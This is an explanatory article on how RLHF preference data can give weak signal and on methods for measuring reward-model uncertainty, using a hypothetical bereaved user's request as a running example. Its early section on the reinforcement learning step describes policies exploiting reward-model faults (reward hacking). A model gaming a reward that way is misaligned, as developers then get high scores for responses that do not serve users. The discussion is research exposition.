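# Detecting where preference and reward data give weak signal

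## How preference data trains a model, and four ways its signal can be weak

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a rater, human or AI, judged better. Companies that build chat assistants use these records to tune a language model after it has learned to predict text. They need the records because a program can't check many of the qualities people want in a response, such as whether a condolence letter is kind. But the records cover topics unevenly. Raters may have compared thousands of pairs of answers about cooking and none about grief, and the tuned model will still respond to a grieving user. Several methods exist for finding the situations where the records give little guidance. A developer who finds one must then choose a remedy, and some remedies, such as paying people to write example responses, are expensive. How training uses the records determines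 what these methods have to look for.

### From demonstrations to a tuned model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the three-step version that later work builds on and used it to make OpenAI's InstructGPT.

The process starts with demonstrations, in which a person reads a prompt and writes the response the model should give. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. Training on a demonstration raises the probability that the model assigns to that response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, developers usually leave the prompt out of the calculation, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.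 In its role of producing responses to prompts, the model being trained is called the policy.

Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the responses came from policies already trained on the demonstrations. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score for a given prompt and response.

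In the reinforcement learning step, the policy responds to prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores the responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely while penalizing drift from the demonstration-trained policy. The reward model is imperfect, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will find responses that score well only because of the reward model's faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also surveys methods that skip the separate reward model and update the policy directly from the preference pairs. The best known of these, direct preference optimization, relies on the same assumption about how scores relate to choices, so most of what follows applies to it too.

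### The Bradley–Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is 0.20. If the rater picked B, it is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

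The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. Since raters only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would fit the data equally well.

The formula also can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. Suppose ten raters compare two responses and split five to five. Each rater may be certain of their choice, or all ten may find the responses equally good and pick at random. The best-fitting scores for the two responses are equal in both cases, so the reward model's output is the same, though a developer would want to handle the two cases quite differently.

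### One hard request

A hypothetical user whose mother died in the spring pastes in a few of her text messages and asks the assistant to write him a birthday message in her voice. Suppose the developer wants the assistant to write a short message that draws on those texts, and to add a sentence of its own that acknowledges his loss and doesn't pretend that his mother is speaking. Another developer might reasonably want the assistant to decline. The example works with either choice, because the question is whether the preference data would train the policy to produce the behaviour the developer wants. The data can fail to do this in four ways.

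The simplest weakness is that the data lack relevant prompts. The data contain pairs about birthday cards and pairs about coping with grief, but none in which someone asks for a message in the voice of a dead parent. The reward model still scores responses to that request, because it scores any text. It has to extrapolate from the birthday cards or the grief advice, which may well imply opposing scores.

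Alternatively, the data may include the prompts but lack the behaviour. Raters saw requests like this one many times, but every response was either a refusal or a list of bereavement services. They picked the gentler refusal, which was the right choice among those options. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives. From such pairs the reward model can learn which refusals are better than others. It learns nothing directly about the message that no rater saw, and a policy that seldom writes such messages will seldom give raters one to judge. Missing prompts and missing behaviour are both coverage gaps, meaning that a kind of prompt or response that matters in use is rare or absent in the data.

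Raters may also disagree. Suppose the pair is now a refusal and the birthday message. Some raters think that imitating the dead does harm, and others think that refusing is cruel. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings behind two public datasets and found that raters diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Little of this looked like carelessness. When the researchers coded the reasons by hand, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a prompt that could be read in several ways. Only 4 or 5% were over whether to comply or refuse. These shares are rough because the coded samples were small. The bereaved user's request could divide raters for more than one reason, since it also isn't clear whether he wants comfort, a keepsake or a draft to edit.

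Finally, raters may agree on the wrong cue. For example, one version of the birthday message might run to 40 words and sound like the mother, while another runs to 300 and sounds like a greeting card. Nearly every rater might pick the longer one because it looks like more effort. Similarly, in an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a labeller rewards a confident tone even though the answer is wrong. Lambert lists length, formatting habits and flattery among the biases that pass from raters into models, and thinks the first two are easier to detect and correct than flattery. Datasets favour longer responses in aggregate, yet Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common single reason for disagreement in both of their datasets, so length can divide raters on some kinds of prompt and create a false consensus on others.

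### Which of these more data would fix

Statisticians divide uncertainty according to whether more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that produces the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training data allows a better forecast than 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and suitable data reduce it.

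Missing prompts are a case of epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, attributes this kind of uncertainty to training on a finite dataset drawn from the very large domain of natural language. Missing behaviour is also epistemic, but extra data help only if they contain the behaviour. Ten thousand more choices between refusals would give the reward model no information about the birthday message.

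Disagreement among raters is aleatoric, meaning that more labels of the same kind won't reduce it. If opinion is evenly split, a thousand more raters will only give a more precise estimate of that split. But whether disagreement counts as aleatoric depends on what information the model has. One more sentence from the user about what he wants might settle some of it, and Liu and colleagues review models that use facts about the rater to predict part of what looked like noise.

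Disagreement can also be lost before training starts, because the standard practice is to reduce several ratings to a majority vote. If six raters out of ten prefer the birthday message, the score gap that matches their opinion is about 0.4. Once the dataset records a single winner, training widens the gap just as it would after a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues measured the gaps given by several reward models, including one trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings. That model's average gap between two responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, wider than the average for diverging raters. Training on every individual rating did not fix the problem. A large score gap is therefore poor evidence that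 raters agreed. The original release of HelpSteer2 had gone further than aggregating ratings and dropped high-disagreement examples altogether.

The wrong cue is a bias, meaning an error in a constant direction, rather than a form of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. More labels from the same raters only reinforce it. It also looks like strong signal. The raters agree, so their ratings show little spread. The pairs are plentiful, so separately trained reward models will tend to give similar scores. Even a test on fresh pairs comes out well, because the raters who labelled those pairs also liked long messages. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among several value estimates and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of human annotations. It then assumes that the error in the reward stays within a bound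 that depends on the uncertainty. A shared wrong cue can break this assumption, because the error can be large while both measurements are close to zero.

### What a demonstration adds

Judging which of two responses is better is usually easier than writing a good one, which is a large part of why developers collect comparisons. They still collect demonstrations because comparisons can only rank existing responses, and a demonstration can supply one that would otherwise not exist.

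The mathematics of the reinforcement learning step makes this precise. Liu and colleagues give the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π_ref is the policy produced by the demonstration stage, and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that policy. The reward scales the probability that π_ref already gives a response. Suppose π_ref almost always refuses the bereaved user and writes the wanted message once in a million attempts. For the message to become as likely as the refusal, its score has to exceed the refusal's by τ · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8τ. That is for the ideal solution. Actual training uses a limited number of sampled responses, and a message that is never sampled earns no reward, however highly the reward model would have scored it. Training on a demonstration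 of the message raises its probability under π_ref directly.

Demonstrations have a weakness too, because a single good response doesn't show which of its features mattered. The birthday message might have been good because of its brevity, its borrowed phrases, or its sentence of acknowledgement. A preference between two messages that differ only in length helps show whether brevity mattered. A developer whose policy already writes the message, but at 300 words, probably needs such pairs more than another good example. Liu and colleagues also point out that for qualities like tone or harmlessness, it is hard to specify one correct response.

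### Low reward, uncertain reward, bad response

It is tempting to look for weak spots by looking for low scores. This runs together three things that can come apart.

The zero point on a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Before reinforcement learning began, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the demonstrations averaged 0. Preference pairs don't fix the zero point for any prompt, so a lower average score on grief prompts than on cooking prompts needn't mean that the grief responses are worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration (how well its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur) and the behaviour it produces, rather than by its raw scores. Rejected responses can also score high. The reward model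 used for *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gave high positive scores to both responses in the pairs from one public dataset, Arena Human Preference.

A reward is uncertain when the data leave a wide range of scores plausible. *RewardUQ* therefore treats the score and its uncertainty as separate outputs. Neither output determines whether a response is bad, which depends on what the developer wants and what the response does for the user.

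The birthday message could get almost any combination of score and uncertainty. If raters have consistently favoured long responses, the good 40-word version gets a low score with little uncertainty. If the data contain nothing like it, the same text might get a middling score with high uncertainty. A brusque refusal may also get a low score with little uncertainty, but in that case the low score is correct.

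### Who makes the data in 2026

AI raters now do much of the judging. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked, partly because of cost. He estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI preference less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but more bias. The rule is more folklore than a measured result, but if it is right, a developer who replaces human raters with AI raters gets less disagreement and more wrong cues. The weakness is then harder to detect, because disagreement leaves traces in the records and wrong cues mostly don't.

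Frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and very little is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. The largest recent human datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. The developers of *Rufus-Air*, which came out in September 2026, considered HelpSteer3, Arena Human Preference and the older HH-RLHF as sources of prompts for reinforcement learning. They chose HH-RLHF, but used none of its human labels in that training and did all the scoring with an existing open reward model. Outsiders who study weak signal therefore work mostly with a handful of public datasets and cannot check how far their findings apply to the private data behind the most widely used assistants.

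## Measuring a reward model's uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, without showing how reliable that score is. Many other scoring rules would have fitted the same comparisons about equally well, and they may disagree widely about a response unlike any in the data. The spread of their scores is the reward model's epistemic uncertainty about that response. A model with billions of parameters has too many such rules to check them all, so researchers either train a handful and compare their scores, or make assumptions that let them calculate the spread with a formula.

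### Full ensembles

The most direct method is to train the reward model several times. Each run starts from the same pretrained language model and uses the same comparisons, but a different random seed changes the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. The finished models then all score the response. If K models give scores r₁ to r_K with mean r̄, the ensemble disagreement is their standard deviation:

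u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ).

Reward models trained with different random seeds give similar scores where the comparisons determine the score, and different scores where it depends partly on the seed.

Training and loading K separate reward models takes a lot of compute and memory. If each consists of a language model with M parameters and a scoring layer with L parameters, the total is K(M + L) parameters. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used three separate models to choose among finished responses, but could not load all three during reinforcement learning. A developer who only wants to screen prompts for weak signal needs less memory, because the models can run one after another.

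An ensemble reveals uncertainty only where its members disagree. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) show this for next-token prediction in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. Pooling the members' predictions removes part of their avoidable error, and that part equals their disagreement. Disagreement doesn't measure the error that remains, because the members share it. In the public model families they fitted, a tenfold increase in model size also cut disagreement by roughly 24 to 37%, so lower disagreement in an ensemble of larger models doesn't prove that the data is better.

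Members of a reward-model ensemble usually share their pretraining too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small language models that shared the first part of their training, then split at different points. A curve fitted to the results predicts that models sharing half of their training disagree about 63% less than models trained fully separately, and that models sharing nine tenths disagree about 82% less. These percentages may not apply to preference training, which is a different task. But shared training probably still reduces disagreement, so a small spread in an ensemble's scores may partly reflect assumptions that every member inherited.

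### Scores need a common zero

Bradley–Terry training ignores constants added to every score, so one ensemble member can score every response 10 points higher than another does. Suppose one model gives two responses 2.0 and 0.5, and a second model gives them 12.0 and 10.5. The models agree perfectly about the comparison, but the standard deviation of their scores for the first response is about 7.1, which could be mistaken for high uncertainty.

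The remedy is to centre each model's scores before comparing them, for example by subtracting the model's average over a fixed set of responses. *RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, instead adds a penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)² during training, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. The paper calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

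Centring only partly solves the problem, because each model still has a free constant for every prompt and the penalty acts only on prompts in the training data. On an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the models can still differ by constants that don't affect which response scores higher. Comparing margins is safer. A margin is the score of one response minus the score of another response to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The developer has to pick the second response, and for the bereaved user's request the natural choice is the refusal that the policy currently writes.

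### Three pairs and five models

Suppose five reward models compare three pairs of responses. The first pair answers a cooking question, a type of question the data cover well. The second pair is the birthday message and a refusal. The third is two condolence letters.

| Pair | Margins of the five models | Mean | Standard deviation | Average predicted probability | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
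|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking answers | 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 73% | 0.84 | 0.003 |
| Birthday message and refusal | 2.5, −1.0, 1.8, −0.3, 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.55 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Condolence letters | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.0 | 0.08 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The first two pairs have the same average margin, so a developer who looked only at averages would treat them alike. For the cooking answers, the predicted share of raters who would choose the first response is between 69% and 77% for every model. For the birthday message, one model predicts 92% and another predicts 27%. More comparisons like the birthday message should bring the models' predictions closer together.

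The condolence letters look uncertain in a different way, because every model predicts a nearly even split. Entropy can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. It measures how unpredictable a choice is, from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for a coin toss. The entropy of the models' averaged prediction equals the average entropy of their separate predictions plus a remainder that comes from disagreement among the models. For the condolence letters, the remainder is close to zero, which fits raters who are divided or indifferent.

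Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the average entropy also includes uncertainty that comes from what all the members have failed to learn. If none of the five models has learned anything about condolence letters, and training has kept all their scores near zero by default, the margins will look the same as if people disagreed about those letters. To tell a gap in the data from real disagreement, the developer has to check whether the data contain such letters and how individual raters judged them.

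### Cheaper ensembles

Members of an ensemble can share most of their parameters. A reward model first turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and its last layer turns the embedding into a score. Developers can freeze the large model, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train several small scoring networks, called heads, on its embeddings. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. The large model processes each response once and all 20 heads use the result, so the ensemble takes little more computation than one model.

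Because the heads have so much in common, *RewardUQ* uses a penalty to keep them different, holding each one near its own random starting point. Where the comparisons carry enough information, they outweigh the penalty and the heads agree. Elsewhere the heads stay near where they began, and the remaining random differences between them provide the uncertainty estimate.

The heads all receive the same embedding, so they can differ only in how they turn it into a score. If the frozen model gives a message in the mother's voice and a greeting-card verse almost the same embedding, every head will score the two texts almost equally, and the ensemble will show little uncertainty that they are equally good. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried a variant in which the shared model keeps training along with K linear heads, which takes M + KL parameters. They warned that sharing the model may considerably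 limit the ensemble's diversity.

Their alternative gives each member a small adapter as well as a head. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters, or 0.8% of the original. If each member's adapter has A parameters, the ensemble needs M + KL + KA parameters. Memory stays close to that of one model, but each adapter changes the embeddings, so K members need K passes through the large model. Adapters performed poorly when trained on a model that had not already been trained to predict rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore tuned the whole model on one preference dataset before training the adapters on another, so the members shared even more of their training. In the next-token experiments of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, pairs of LoRA models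 disagreed two to four times less than pairs trained from the same checkpoint with all parameters updated.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, score the same response repeatedly, and use the standard deviation of the scores to measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applied this method to a policy trained by direct preference optimization, where a response's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. It used a dropout layer just before the policy's last layer to compute 20 rewards per response.

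The trouble is that this spread need not measure missing data. *POETS* (2026) calls dropout a weak proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because it doesn't start high and fall as evidence accumulates. A single linear layer shows why. If the score is Σ θᵢzᵢ, where the zᵢ are the numbers in the embedding and the θᵢ are learned weights, then dropping each zᵢ with probability p, and scaling up the rest to compensate, gives a variance of

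p/(1 − p) · Σ θᵢ²zᵢ².

The variance formula does not include the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as much data leaves the variance unchanged if the weights stay the same. A feature that never affected any comparison may well have a weight near zero. It then adds almost nothing to the variance, even though it is the feature the data provides the least information about. Larger networks behave in more complicated ways, but the developer still chooses the dropout rate.

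Dropout can also be slow to train. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compared training time and peak memory on a commonsense-reasoning benchmark, with one ordinary adapter as the baseline. Dropout took about four times as long to train. An ensemble took three times as long and used three times the peak memory. The paper's own method, which learns a probability distribution over a single adapter, took 1.23 times as long and used almost no extra memory.

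### The Bayesian linear head

A formula can replace the ensemble if the head is simple enough. Freeze the large model again, let z be the embedding of a prompt with its response, and let the score be θᵀz, a weighted sum of the numbers in z. Before seeing any data, assume that the weights are independent, centred on zero, and have variance 1/λ. The comparisons then narrow down the plausible weights. Approximating what remains by a bell curve around the best fit gives an uncertainty for every response:

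u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over all the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix.

H adds up the ways the compared responses differed. A pair that differed only in length adds to H only along the direction for length. Because u uses the inverse of H, a direction in which H is large contributes little uncertainty. If the compared responses never differed along a direction, the model's initial uncertainty in that direction is unchanged, because no rater's choice could have depended on it.

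For example, an embedding might have just two numbers, one for length and one for how closely a response imitates a particular person. If λ is 1 and the data hold 100 comparisons, each between responses one unit apart in length and equal in imitation, then H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response at (1, 0) has u = √(1/101), or about 0.1, while a response at (0, 1) has u = 1. Adding more comparisons between responses equal in imitation, such as two refusals, would not change the second figure.

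A feature can also appear in every comparison without differing between the two responses. Both responses to a cooking question are about cooking, so the difference z⁺ − z⁻ has almost no component in the cooking direction, and ten thousand cooking comparisons barely reduce the uncertainty there. A developer who ranks single responses by u might therefore flag cooking as a gap. The cause is again the free constant for each prompt, and using margins again avoids the problem. The uncertainty of the margin between responses A and B is √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d is the difference between their embeddings, so whatever A and B have in common cancels.

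The full derivation weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability for the preferred response. The weight is 0.25 when the model scores the two responses equally and about 0.045 when their scores differ by 3, because a choice the model can confidently predict is less informative. These weights change whenever the model does. *RewardUQ*, following earlier work, omits them so that new comparisons can be added to H without recomputing the whole sum. Without the weights, H doesn't depend on which response the raters chose, since swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves each term the same. The resulting measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore ignores rater disagreement, and its quality is limited by that of the frozen embedding.

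It also takes little compute. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that it requires one pass through the model plus a matrix–vector product whose size grows with the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that product takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible compared with a pass through a model with billions of parameters.

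### Models that predict a mean and a variance

A reward model can instead learn how much its raters vary. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built a model whose head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. (It outputs the logarithm of s, which keeps s positive.) They trained it on HelpSteer2, where responses carry a numerical score for each attribute. For a score R, one version of their training minimizes

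log s + (R − μ)²/(2s²).

A larger s reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the first term, so the best s is the typical distance between the predicted mean and the scores of similar responses. s estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and predicting it adds almost no compute to an ordinary reward model.

There are several reasons to be careful with s. It includes the model's own errors as well as variation among raters, because both make μ differ from R. HelpSteer2 was also an awkward choice of data for this purpose, because its original release left out the examples on which raters disagreed most. The version that did best on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, used a different loss. That loss penalized the squared distance between R and a reward drawn at random from the predicted distribution, which averages (μ − R)² + s². This sum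 is smallest when s is zero, however much raters vary. This version scored 92.9, compared with 91.7 for the version with the formula above and 92.0 for a model with no variance output. Better accuracy is therefore not evidence that s measures what its name suggests.

On unfamiliar prompts, the model has to extrapolate s too. Lou and colleagues therefore also used an ensemble, training three of these models and measuring epistemic uncertainty as the largest difference between any two models' rewards.

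In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use a single model, but train it to predict a series of quantiles. The developer then uses held-out examples to adjust the interval between a lower and an upper quantile until it contains, say, 90% of the true scores. They compared this method with a dozen others by checking each method's predicted scores on the half of the test items to which it assigned the least uncertainty. The ranking of the older methods depended on the dataset and the measure. Full ensembles had half the squared error of dropout on UltraFeedback (0.47 against 0.95), but a larger error on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.11 against 0.07). The new method came first on every measure. However, its intervals mix both kinds of uncertainty, and the 90% guarantee assumes that new examples resemble the held-out ones, which is not true where there is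 a coverage gap.

### What RewardUQ compared

*RewardUQ* compared four of these methods: 20 heads on a frozen model, 8 LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 repetitions, and the Bayesian linear head. The base models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 versions of Qwen 3 with 0.6 to 8 billion, already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit computation, the LoRA and dropout runs used models of at most 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and repeated the training on a Skywork dataset of 77,000 pairs and the Tulu 3 dataset of 273,000. They tested all the resulting models on RewardBench.

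Each method gives a response an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and ranks the preferred response higher. The confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A good method has a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate. Because one can raise both by narrowing the intervals, *RewardUQ* combines them into a ranking score:

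confident-true rate / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − confident-false rate / ((1 − w) + 0.2w),

where w is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Imagine a model that gets 80 pairs in 100 right. If it is confident about all 100, its score is 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36, or about 0.40. If it is confident about 65 of them and wrong on only 5 of those, it scores about 0.58. Being confident about nothing scores zero.

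The overlap rule is strict because the intervals for two responses can overlap even when every member of an ensemble ranks them the same way. This can happen when each response's scores vary widely across the members, which makes both intervals wide. The rates also depend on β, which was 2 for the heads and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling helped the two methods with frozen embeddings most. With general-purpose starting models, those two did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can change the embeddings. Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers put down to overconfidence in the larger models.

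When training starts from an already tuned reward model, as advised, the estimators measure only how well the final training set constrains the head or the adapters. The 26 million earlier pairs affect the estimates only through the embeddings they shaped. A subject that the earlier pairs covered but the final set lacks can therefore come out as uncertain, even though the full training history has no gap there.

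Every method was well calibrated, with the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates always below 0.10. This is only weak evidence in the methods' favor, because the test has to count each pair in both orders, so a model that predicted 50% for everything would have a calibration error of zero. The confidence bounds were also mostly sound, but those from the ensemble of heads were much worse on the largest general-purpose model.

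*RewardUQ* judged the estimates on fixed pairs and ran no downstream tests. It deliberately left out reinforcement learning, because many other things affect a training run and would obscure the quality of an estimate. It also didn't remove a subject from the training data to see whether u rose on that subject, which is what a developer looking for coverage gaps would most want to know. The study helps with choosing an estimator, but it doesn't establish how well any estimator finds missing data.

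### How noisy five models are

The number of models also matters, because a standard deviation from five models is a rough estimate. Hahami and colleagues, who want to use the variance to lower uncertain rewards during training, give the relative error of a variance estimated from K ensemble members as √(2/(K − 1)). That is about 71% for five members, 53% for the 8 adapters in *RewardUQ*, and 32% for the 20 heads. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. The formula assumes that the members' scores follow a bell curve, and heavier tails make the error larger.

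In the example above, the standard deviation across five models was 1.55 for the birthday message. Assuming the outputs of such models are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.93 to 4.4. For the cooking answers, it runs from 0.09 to 0.45. These intervals don't overlap, so the models clearly disagree more about the birthday message. Measured standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2 would be too close to show a clear difference between two pairs, and a list of prompts ranked by five-model disagreement will contain many such cases.

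Averaging over many similar prompts reduces this error less than it would if the errors were independent, because the same five models score every prompt. Suppose a developer collects 100 requests to write in the voice of someone who has died, measures the models' disagreement on each, and takes the mean of the 100 variances. With independent errors, the relative error would fall from 71% to 7%. But if one model happened to end its training giving unusually high scores to imitations of the dead, it will differ from the other four on all 100 requests, and averaging won't remove the effect of that chance difference.

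The size of the effect depends on how strongly members' deviations on one item predict their deviations on another. Call this correlation ρ, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for every two items and that each item has the same true variance. With n items, the relative error of the average variance is

√(2/(K − 1)) · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ²)/n).

With 100 items and five models, the error is 7% if ρ is 0, about 36% if ρ is 0.5, and about 64% if ρ is 0.9. As the number of items grows, the error falls toward 71% times ρ but never below it. Items in a cluster are alike by construction, so ρ may well be high in clusters where the models disagree about the whole kind of request. Averaging would then reduce the error least in the clusters where the developer most wants a precise estimate.

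It still evens out the quirks of individual prompts and makes the result depend less on which requests the developer happened to collect. Comparisons between clusters may also be somewhat steadier than the figures themselves, since a member that is eccentric everywhere raises the disagreement in all of them. Beyond that, the only way to reduce the sampling error is to train more members. Twenty heads take little compute to train, but they all use the same representation of the text. Five separate models take far more compute and give a noisier estimate of the spread, but that spread reflects more of the ways the reward model could be wrong. The Bayesian head has no sampling error of this kind because its formula is equivalent to using infinitely many heads, though all of them are linear and read the same frozen embedding.

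## How well disagreement finds missing data

A developer who ranks prompts by a reward model's uncertainty to find gaps in the data can run into two kinds of error: false alarms, where uncertainty is high but more data of the same kind would do little good, and misses, where uncertainty is low but the data are absent or misleading.

Researchers usually count ranking errors instead of gaps in the data, because benchmarks come with labels and nobody has a list of the gaps. The imaginary model from earlier ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. It is confident about 65 pairs and wrong on 5 of those, and it is uncertain about the other 35 and wrong on 15. Flagging the uncertain pairs would miss 5 of the 20 errors, and 20 of the 35 flagged pairs would be ones the model ranked correctly. Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't fully show where data are missing. A reward model may misrank a pair because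 the data contain nothing like it, but also because the pair is hard or the benchmark's label is wrong.

### Uncertainty and ranking errors

The best evidence that uncertainty is useful comes from a single model rather than an ensemble. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. The model takes both responses as input together and predicts the margin directly, so it has no free constant for each prompt. Its last layer, which is related to the Bayesian linear head, computes uncertainty from how far a pair lies from the training pairs.

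They tested it on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 11,943 from RM-Bench, a benchmark built to expose reward models biased by style. Accuracy fell on both as uncertainty rose. Average uncertainty was also higher on the two benchmarks than on HelpSteer2 data, even among pairs with similar predicted margins, so close calls alone don't explain the gap. The reported p-values are below 10⁻²⁹, but with thousands of pairs even a weak relationship would produce a tiny p-value.

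Another of their experiments shows more clearly how well uncertainty predicts errors. They replaced the reward model's answers on its most uncertain pairs with those of DeepSeek-R1, a slower and stronger model, and compared the result with replacing the same number of answers at random. If uncertainty were unrelated to errors, the two would do equally well. On RM-Bench, the reward model alone scored 68.0% and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 88.1%. Replacing the most uncertain 44% of answers gave 81.9%, which is 69% of the possible improvement. Random replacement gave 77.1%, which is 45%. On RewardBench, where about the same share of answers was replaced, choosing them by uncertainty gave 86% of the possible improvement and choosing them at random gave 36%.

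The advantage over random replacement was uneven. On RewardBench's safety pairs, random replacement did slightly better at the two largest budgets, but this may be chance, because DeepSeek-R1 was less than two points better than the reward model there. The results on RM-Bench's hard pairs are more worrying, because those pairs test whether a model can judge correctly despite misleading style. The reward model got 45% of them right, which is worse than random guessing. Replacing the uncertain answers achieved 94% of the possible improvement on easy pairs but 60% on hard ones. The figure for random replacement also fell, from 56% to 42%, so part of the drop has some other cause. But the reward model's uncertainty was relatively low on many of the correctable errors in hard pairs, as one would expect if it had learned a wrong cue.

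DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the uncertain pairs. When it judged about a quarter of the RewardBench pairs, the whole evaluation took 540 seconds if those pairs were chosen for uncertainty and 361 if they were chosen at random. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the uncertain pairs are harder. That makes uncertainty useful for deciding when to consult a stronger judge, but less useful for finding gaps in the data. Some of the largest improvements were in mathematics and code, where a reward model may need better reasoning more than it needs more comparisons.

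Pan and colleagues found that predictions were generally more accurate on low-uncertainty items than on randomly chosen ones, but not consistently across datasets and measures. According to Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that using an ensemble to choose which pairs to label did no better than choosing at random, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

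### Disagreement without a gap

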